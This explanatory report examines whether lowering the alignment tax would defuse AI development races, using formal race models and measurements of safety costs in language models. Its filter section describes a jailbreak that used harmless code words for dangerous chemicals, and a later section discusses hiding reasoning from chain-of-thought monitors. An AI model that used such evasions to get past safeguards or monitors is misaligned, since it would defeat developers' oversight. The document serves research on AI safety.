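# Whether a small alignment tax would defuse dangerous AI development races

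## The alignment tax, the race and the claim that links them

AI alignment is the work of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that reliably pursue what their developers intend. The developers discussed here are the companies and state projects that build the most capable systems. The *alignment tax* (some writers say *safety tax*) is the extra time, money or computing power a developer must spend, or the performance it must give up, to make a system aligned instead of unaligned. Between about 2016 and 2020, people who wrote on AI strategy feared that developers racing one another would refuse to accept this tax and would build powerful systems that nobody could control. Their fear also gives a reason for hope, because if the tax is what makes a race dangerous, researchers can end the danger by bringing the tax close to zero, without a treaty, a regulator or a truce between rivals.

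### What a developer pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a policy paper from OpenAI, describes what companies give up to develop AI responsibly. Safety measures can reduce performance, as when a speed cap makes a self-driving car safer but its trips longer. Companies also spend time and money on testing, choosing training data and researching whether a system is reliable. They lose revenue when they decide not to build something, such as a facial recognition system that might undermine civil liberties. The paper's subject, "responsible development", is wider than alignment because it includes protecting against misuse and studying a system's effects on society. Some of these burdens would therefore remain even if the alignment tax were zero.

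Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a more exact account for language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a drop in how well the aligned model does a task, compared with the unaligned one. Development taxes are researchers' time, computing power and the wages of people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a raw model and having a version aligned enough to release. Leike also proposed measuring performance losses in a common unit, the extra computing power the aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to match the unaligned model's score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100 percent. The tax can be negative, because training a model to be helpful sometimes improves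 its performance.

In a race, spending more money and taking more time have different effects. A rich developer can pay a large computing bill without being delayed, but three extra months of testing shorten its lead over the next developer by three months, however rich it is.

*Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, describes two extremes. Alignment either doesn't reduce performance at all, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, or it eliminates performance entirely. The disputed cases all fall between these extremes, mostly near the first.

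### What makes development a race

Askell and colleagues reserve the term *technological race* for a competition to develop a technology in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. The *prize* is what a developer gains by finishing ahead of its rivals, apart from the value of the technology itself, which a company that finishes second still gets. The prize might consist of patents, customers who find it inconvenient to switch, or an early claim on scarce chips, data and researchers.

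Askell and colleagues say they are unsure whether AI offers such a prize. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the rules are clearer, and some studies of other industries conclude that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that holds for AI, developers gain less from speed and from cutting corners. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a study of pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. Leike noted that software companies that rent a language model over the internet can easily switch suppliers, so an early lead does not lock them in. But this also means that a developer whose aligned model performs a little worse may lose customers quickly.

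Early writing often assumed that an AI race has a finish line, a system so far ahead of all others that its owner can no longer be caught. Askell and colleagues call the case for this speculative and describe an alternative, a perpetual race, in which developers keep trying to stay ahead of one another. Both kinds of race create pressure for speed, but a developer that arrives a month late may lose the whole prize if there is a finish line, while in a perpetual race it loses some rank for a while and can try to win it back. The same tax should therefore be easier to bear in a perpetual race. The pressure also depends on how close the developers are to one another. Askell and colleagues cite economic research in which perpetual races tend to produce one entrenched leader, and the further ahead that leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed.

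Such a contest becomes a public danger because of an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that the one causing it doesn't take into account. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Such a fault threatens the cars' buyers, who can sue or shop elsewhere, but it also threatens pedestrians, who never chose the car. Askell and colleagues expect companies, including AI developers, to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers. Competition makes this worse. When one developer cuts its safety work to go faster, the others see their chances fall and cut theirs too. They all end up in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had published a mathematical model of this "race to the bottom" in 2016.

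Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and safety testing costs them a great deal, yet they do not generally race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues suggest that this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures. So a high safety tax need not lead to disaster if companies are made to do the safety work. A low tax matters most without that pressure, and in 2019 very little regulation addressed AI.

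### How the claim took shape

In February 2017, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much time alignment would add to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) responds to readers who accepted that a highly capable AI would not be aligned by default but doubted that aligning it would cause much delay. It compares two projects with the same ideas and computing power, one that cuts every corner and one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25 percent. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project needs at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. The two-year figure therefore applies whenever the corner-cutting project would take more than four years.

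The support for this is mostly analogy. Yudkowsky wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA has produced almost error-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons would work faster if they operated on large plants and were allowed to kill one in ten. A careful AI project would likewise need extra components for monitoring, longer tests and more people to approve each change, and it would have to give up some quick solutions. The analogies make it plausible that safety takes longer in AI too, but they are much weaker support for the figure of 50 percent, which nobody had measured. Several of the listed precautions also reflect an idea of AI design that predates today's language models.

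Other documents of the time took the cost of safety for granted and addressed the competition between developers. The "Race Avoidance" principle, one of the Asilomar AI Principles that came out of a conference in California in January 2017, calls on teams to cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Conn (2017) explained the worry behind it in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the conference. The first to develop a technology gain the money, prestige and market power, so developers have every incentive to hurry.

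A year later, OpenAI's Charter (2018) warned that the last stage before AGI could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping that promise would remove one competitor, so that the leader could take more time over safety, but it would not lower the alignment tax. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer set of commitments from OpenAI's chief executive, does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

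Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk at an effective altruism conference by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who worked on alignment at OpenAI, and reports that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between making an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and making one that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a reference page that cites the talk's 2020 transcript, summarizes his two approaches to the tax. People can find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or by helping groups of them to agree. Or they can reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

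Both routes are part of a larger scheme. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) is the short post that presented the talk's slides. In a comment on it, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the main diagram divides the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. The tax appears only under alignment, so Christiano did not offer a low tax as a solution to everything that might go wrong.

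### The claim at its strongest

He did expect a great deal from it. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an undated essay of his, opens with the view that AI systems both efficient and safe would settle the most serious concerns about AI risk, however well or badly society coordinates. OpenAI drew a milder version from the work of Askell and her coauthors. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), cheaper and easier precautions reduce the temptation to ignore them, as one of several things that help rivals cooperate. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

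1. Developers do not want disasters. A large one would hit their own staff and owners along with everyone else, and smaller ones bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules.
2. They skip safety work only because it costs them position against their rivals.
3. So if safety work costs almost nothing, they will not skip it.

Leike's essay shows that "only" is too strong. Even a developer without rivals has reasons to avoid an alignment method with a high tax, because customers pay less for a weaker model and the developer loses sales while the release is delayed. But these reasons weaken as the tax falls, so the conclusion still holds.

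A simple model in Christiano's essay allows a rough estimate of how much a lower tax would help. In the model, a system's output is proportional to its efficiency, and its safety is the expected share of that output that its user keeps. Suppose a safe system loses a fraction *t* of its output to the alignment tax, while an unsafe one loses nothing but has a probability *p* of going wrong and leaving its user with nothing. Someone who cares only about their own expected return compares 1 − *t* with 1 − *p*, and picks the unsafe system whenever *p* is smaller than *t*. It follows, though Christiano does not say so, that the tax is the upper limit on the risk such a person would choose to run. That limit is 90 percent if safe systems are ten times less efficient, and 1 percent if the tax is 1 percent.

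That is the best argument for the claim, but it also implies that even a 10 percent tax may be too large. To avoid that tax, a developer could still choose to run a 9 percent chance of catastrophe, a risk that may be acceptable to the developer but to nobody else. A prize for finishing first further increases the risk a developer would accept.

Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could handle a remaining efficiency gap of 10 percent between safe and unsafe systems, but that it probably could not handle a tenfold one. If the gap is small, engineers' preference for working on safe projects might be enough, or regulation that makes unsafe projects slightly harder. He calculated that with a tenfold gap, the resources controlled by unsafe projects could increase their share of influence 30 to 1,000 times in a decade, so even a few holdouts would soon matter a great deal. He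 made the same point in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, where he asked for alignment methods whose share of the total cost falls toward zero as systems grow more powerful. Without such methods, the most efficient systems will by default belong to whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, even if the average developer is cautious.

Leike was more worried about a 10 percent performance tax, which he wrote might already be prohibitive in a market without common standards. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he conceded that the products differed in other ways too. His view is closer to Christiano's than it first appears, because Christiano was counting on at least a little regulation or informal cooperation, while Leike was describing a market with neither.

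Even a tax near zero might leave a race dangerous, for several reasons. Developers may engage in *offsetting*, giving up part of a gain in safety to go faster. Even if aligning a system takes little effort, checking that it worked may take months, and a developer in a hurry can skip the check. A developer willing to take precautions may drop them because it does not trust its rivals to take theirs. Secrecy can leave developers guessing how close their rivals are, and can keep a low-tax alignment method from those who need it. Developers rushing to release a product can put an aligned system into use before anyone has prepared for its mistakes or misuse. Alignment also does not prevent every harm, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still help that owner start a war or put millions of people out of work.

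## How a race turns the cost of safety into risk

Christiano's calculation involves one person choosing between a safe system and an unsafe one, with no rival. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how several developers behave when each is afraid of losing to the others. Many formal models of AI races still start from this short report, which was written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published in a journal in 2016. With one small addition, the report also gives the best formal argument that a low alignment tax would make a race safe.

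### Capability minus safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner that chose 0.7 gave up 0.7 points of its score to reduce the chance of disaster to 30 percent.

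A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* toward that rival. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Since a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions, µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, two teams usually differ by more than a point, which is too much for the weaker one to make up by being reckless. If µ is 0.1, their capabilities differ by at most 0.1, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how much risk each team takes.

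Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might get there gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to another team's last reduction.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, which the paper finds can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the paper's formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 83 percent, because the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the best. With two teams, either halving the enmity or doubling µ lowers the risk to 42 percent. As µ approaches zero, teams take no precautions. Extra teams lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill counts for a lot. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

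Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. They saw little that anyone could do about µ, which the technology largely determines, beyond steering research toward approaches in which taking risks gains a team very little. Christiano later proposed something similar, which he called reducing the alignment tax.

### Putting a price on safety

In the paper's model, a full unit of safety always subtracts a full point. To show the effect of a smaller deduction, this section extends the model so that a safety level of *s* subtracts *t* × *s* points, where *t* is the alignment tax.

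Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by being less safe. To make up the lead, the rival has to go lower by a little more than *D*/*t*, so it wins with a safety level just under *s* − *D*/*t*. That level is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader wins and the rival can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

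*s* − *D*/*t* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* > *D*/(*t* × *e*).

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting its rival to do this, and it chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/(*t* × *e*)).

When *t* = 1, the formula reduces to *D*/*e*, the result Armstrong and colleagues found for known capabilities. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster at full enmity.

| Leader's lead | *t* = 1 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.05 |
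|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 80% |

The top row shows the outcome that people who hope for a small tax have in mind. These teams hate losing as much as the model allows, and no treaty or regulator restrains them, yet the winner takes every precaution once the tax falls to 0.2. Halving the tax from 1 to 0.5 removes only 20 points of risk, while cutting it further to 0.2 removes the remaining 60.

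The lower rows are less encouraging. The risk disappears only once the tax falls to *D*/*e*, so the closer the rivals are, the smaller the tax must be. If the teams are exactly level, any tax above zero leaves some risk. A leader at full enmity can do as many months of safety work as it is ahead. If aligning a system takes two extra years, Yudkowsky's highest guess, a six-month lead leaves time for a quarter of the work, and the risk is 75 percent. If it takes six months, the same lead leaves time for all of it.

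Nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be, so it also helps to average the risk over all possible leads. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 1, the average risk falls from 67 percent at *t* = 1 to 19 percent at *t* = 0.2, 10 percent at *t* = 0.1 and 1 percent at *t* = 0.01. With five teams, it is still 22 percent at *t* = 0.1. A *t* of 0.1 means that complete safety sets a team back by a tenth of the largest possible gap between two teams, which nobody has measured. These values of *t* are therefore not percentages in Leike's sense.

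The leader in this argument cuts safety only because the team behind it is ready to gamble. There is some evidence that people who have fallen behind do take such gambles. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. However, they were playing a game and did not risk losing a company or a country.

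### When luck can decide the winner

Evenly matched teams need a zero tax because the team with the higher score is certain to win, however small its lead. A team just behind can therefore go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety. A 2018 post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, traces the race to the bottom in a simple model to this sudden jump in the chance of winning, and finds a similar jump in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah argued that such jumps mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody is sure who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value.

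Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed the model so that a higher score improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A number *m*, the *decisiveness* of the race, sets how sharply that chance rises with the score. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Another calculation made for this report adds an alignment tax, *t*, to their contest. When two rivals are exactly level, each wins half the time, so cutting safety by a small amount *x* lowers a team's expected payoff by *x*/2. The cut also raises its chance of winning by *m* × *t* × *x*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, where *e* is enmity and *s* is the safety level. The two effects balance at *s* = 2/(*m* × *t* × *e*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. When *m* is 10, a team 0.1 points ahead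 wins 73 percent of the time, and level rivals with full enmity take every precaution if *t* is 0.2 or less. When *m* is 100, a lead of only 0.01 gives the same chance of winning, and *t* has to be 0.02 or less.

How small the tax must be between close rivals therefore depends on how much luck there is in AI research. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lot of luck where researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and less where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Developers that mostly enlarge and refine a known kind of system seem closer to the second case, which requires a smaller tax.

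Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also models a contest that luck can decide, but drops the assumption that only one team completes an AI. Every player completes a product and competes with it for the prize. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, and the least restricted product determines the risk for everyone. A player that is more careful than the rest therefore hurts its own chances without reducing the risk. In equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, and how loose these are depends on the player that values winning most. A lower tax helps, because loosening restrictions then adds less strength. But the worst outcome, complete recklessness by everyone, remains an equilibrium as long as restrictions weaken a product at all. Polborn notes that players may well settle on the best equilibrium instead, and would do so if they moved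 in turn.

### Safety as a dial

In Armstrong's model, teams can adjust their safety level precisely and know exactly what each level achieves. Each equal increase in safety work also removes the same amount of risk, so a finite lead can be enough for perfect safety. Suppose instead that six months of work halves the risk and every further six months halves what is left. Two years of work would then leave about 6 percent of the original risk, and no lead would be long enough to reach zero. A smaller alignment tax would still help, but there would be no threshold at which the danger ends. A developer that cannot tell a safety level of 0.6 from one of 0.9 also cannot know how much of its lead to use for safety work.

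In the model, a team can change its speed only by changing how safe it is. Later models treat the pace of development as a separate choice. Examples are *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

### Who suffers the disaster

Competition often makes products safer. Manufacturers of cars and baby goods advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. But the market may not stop a race from lowering safety, even if a failed AI could hurt only its developer and its customers. Buyers don't always want safety. When Ford sold seat belts as a 27-dollar option, about 2 percent of its customers bought them. People in a contest will also endanger themselves. In a war of attrition, each side uses up its own resources to outlast the other, even when no bystanders are harmed.

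Much of the risk in the extended model can come from the harm a disaster does to others. If a disaster instead hurts only the team that causes it, the loser receives 1 − *e* whatever happens. The rival then undercuts when *s* − *D*/*t* is greater than 1 − *e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of 1 − *e* + *D*/*t*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1, a tax of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 40 percent, compared with 80 percent when the disaster hits everyone. At full enmity, when the loser receives nothing, the risk is the same in both versions. The risk also disappears at the same tax, *D*/*e*, in both, so harm to others can increase the risk above that tax but doesn't change how low the tax must be to remove it.

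Enmity depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it compares what a team loses when a rival succeeds with what it loses in a disaster. If the loss from a disaster is ten times as great, enmity is 0.1, and a lead of only 0.02 is enough for complete safety at a tax of 0.2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to two states that can either pause for full safety or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, if the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, each prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival once it considers a catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to prefer pausing while its rival races, that ratio has to be about 8.9.

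### Racing at an expected loss

Fear of ruin has no such effect in the model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Two states can each deploy an AI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The AI is safe with probability *π*, and if it is not, both states lose *R*. In a winner-takes-all race, the state that deploys first has an expected payoff of *πV* − (1 − *π*)*R* − *I*, and the other has an expected payoff of −(1 − *π*)*R*.

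The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Going first is better once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, but deployment is profitable in itself only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*R*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, because a state there deploys even though it expects a loss. Suppose *I* is 1, *π* is 80 percent and *R* is 20. The states then deploy once the AI is worth 1.25, although deployment is not profitable until it is worth 6.25. If the loss from ruin doubles, the second threshold rises to 11.25 and the first stays the same. A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's will deploy at an even lower value. If it puts its own chance of success at 85 percent and its rival's at 80, it will deploy an AI of any value.

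Roussel and Tan disagree about what a state achieves by holding back. Tan compares going first with going second at a single moment, when the probability of safety is already fixed and the rival is ready to deploy. In Armstrong's model, the winner's precautions determine the risk, so a team that declines to cut its precautions below its rival's makes the eventual winner safer. Tan's result is convincing for the last days of a race against a rival that is certain to deploy, but much weaker for the preceding years, when a rival under less pressure might use the extra time to make its system safer.

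A lower tax also helps in Tan's model, where the tax is a delay and *π* rises with the time spent on safety research. Under winner-takes-all, the suicide region is (1 − *π*)*R*/*π* wide. If faster research raised *π* from 80 to 99 percent, the width in the example would shrink from 5 to 0.2. With an *R* of 2,000, it would still be about 20, so even a very small remaining risk matters greatly when the possible loss is enormous.

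Tan's remedies change the payoffs rather than the tax. One requires a developer to deposit money, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To close the region, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still delay deployment. The other remedy has the winner share the prize with the loser, who would need about 44 percent of it in the example with an *R* of 20.

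*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that companies may race even when they expect to be worse off for it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, but they race for it anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

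Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result on the number of competitors. As long as players value winning much less than they fear catastrophe, two rivals are the most reckless, because a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins when there are many players. The two results are compatible because the later model also counts the effect of splitting a fixed stock of resources among more firms. Together, they mean that theory alone cannot settle whether a merger between developers would make a race safer.

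In the 2026 model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each has enough for both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they raise the risk. An alignment method that needed fewer resources would free up the rest much as a larger budget does, so its benefit might also depend on how many developers are competing, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

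## How large the alignment tax is

Experiments on language models have measured the points a model loses on standard tests after alignment training, the extra computing power a safeguard uses, and the share of harmless requests it refuses. These are all narrower than the *t* of the race models, which no experiment has measured. Most of the measured taxes are small, some are negative, and a few are very large. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, the unaligned system that researchers compare with the aligned one.

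### Early results

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues tested a method that takes very little effort. They put a prompt of about 4,600 words before each question, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They compared the same models with and without the prompt, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On two tests of writing code, the prompt made small models significantly worse but noticeably improved the two largest. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every size, though changing the format of the questions affected scores much more. The paper warns that stronger methods might still carry a large alignment tax.

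Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured an alignment tax in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank a model's answers. They used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to produce answers that the second model rated highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Mixing in the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on during this training reduced all these losses. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on a test of common sense but still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

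InstructGPT's two main training stages used about 1.8 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, not counting experimental runs or the contractors' pay. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A model that small needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power to run, so the tax on these tasks, measured in Leike's unit of extra computing power, was far below zero.

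### Reasoning lost to safety training

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. They drew the examples from either DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed thought comes before each refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long chains of reasoning. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

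| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (the baseline) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Baseline + SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Baseline + DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. For each point of harm removed, DirectRefusal lowered accuracy about twice as much as SafeChain did. These results suggest that, unlike in Armstrong's race model, the last units of safety may reduce performance more than the first, although two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

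The tax also depended on the model. Training a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on SafeChain lowered its score on a test of graduate-level science by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. But harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 percent. Training a third model, LIMO, on the same data lowered its score by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers.

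These results are for a simple method in which safety training comes last and overwrites some of what the model has learned. Other researchers have tried to avoid this damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several earlier attempts, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that meet automatically checkable criteria. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text much earlier, to the data from which a model first learns language, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

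Researchers disagree about whether such methods can remove the tax entirely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the methods it reviewed left a slight loss. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that studies of the tax measure different things, and it advises against assuming that some loss is unavoidable. The large losses in *Safety Tax* are therefore better evidence of how much careless safety training can reduce performance than of how much performance a leading developer has to give up.

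### Filters around a model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate filter. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly prevent misuse, so their running cost counts as alignment tax only in a broad sense, but it is among the best documented for any safeguard.

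*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first-generation filters added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent.

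A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that uses less computing power and is harder to fool. The old system checked questions and answers separately, so attackers could ask the model to use harmless code words for dangerous chemicals. The first improvement was a filter that reads each answer together with its question. This filter caught more of these tricks but used 50 percent more computing power than the old system.

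They then reduced the computing power needed by screening conversations in two stages, so that the more demanding filter runs only on what a lighter one flags as suspicious. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. The whole system uses 3.5 percent as much computing power as the first generation, or about 0.8 percent of what it takes to run the model. People paid to attack it found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often per attempt as in the first generation.

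Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. Much of that drop may come from changes to the filters' sensitivity settings. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with new settings, it refused 0.073 percent of real traffic, so the new design itself cut refusals by about a third from that level.

### Keeping reasoning readable

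If a model writes out its reasoning, people or other AI systems can check it for signs of bad behavior. But each word takes computing power to write, so developers train models to reason more briefly, and brief reasoning may leave out the steps a monitor needs. The alignment tax is then the extra computing power a developer uses to keep the reasoning informative.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured this with GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. They first trained it to reason more briefly. On a set of difficult science questions, this lowered its score for complete and understandable reasoning from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as judged by another AI model. They then trained it again, rewarding reasoning that made its answers easier to predict. This recovered 56 percent of the lost score and gave up about 20 percent of the saving in length.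 On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss and gave up 28 percent of the saving, so each point of recovery gave up more than three times as much of the saving. They did not restore the full score on any test, so it is unknown how much of the saving that would take.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly, in 15 combinations of model and method. In 11 of them, the written reasoning became less useful for predicting how the model would answer similar questions, mostly because the model's answers became less consistent. But a monitor could usually still tell when a user's opinions or a misleading hint had influenced an answer, except after very heavy shortening. In one case, the reasoning became 65 percent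 shorter and a better guide to the model's answers.

The alignment tax could be larger if models reason better without writing their steps down. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) argues for moving part of the reasoning into a model's internal numbers, which people can't simply read. It bases this partly on an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, in which penalizing long answers shortened them from an average of 78 tokens (pieces of words) to 29 but lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 54 to 36 percent. If hidden reasoning saves the same computing power without that loss, a developer who insists on readable reasoning must either use more computing power or accept lower accuracy. Because the model was so small, the experiment is weak evidence of how large this disadvantage would be for the most capable systems.

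The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It adds that other considerations may override this advice. Outsiders can hardly judge such decisions, because they don't see the designs a company rejected. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* therefore asks companies to publish evidence on how a model's design and training affect the readability of its reasoning.

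### The case for a negative tax

Some writers think the word "tax" is misleading because alignment makes products better. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that constraining a model often makes it worth buying. A raw language model only continues a text, and may respond to a question with more questions, while a model trained on human feedback tries to answer it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the same comparison between GPT-4 and its raw version. *Alignment and capabilities* adds the example of debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue with each other before a judge. In an early experiment, debate also made image classification more accurate.

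If this held for alignment in general, racing would encourage alignment. Even a developer who cared only about winning would adopt the safest methods, because they would also produce the strongest systems. *The case for a negative alignment tax* therefore recommends looking for techniques that improve both safety and capability.

The argument's weakness is that its baseline is a raw language model, which hardly any company's main rival sells. A careful developer has to worry about a rival who does all the training customers will pay for and skips the rest. InstructGPT gained its advantage over GPT-3 mainly by doing what users asked, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases it also followed instructions that could cause harm. When they told it to write something toxic, its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's. *Safety Tax* uses a baseline more relevant to a race. It starts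 with a model that is already useful but has had no further safety training, and it finds a positive tax.

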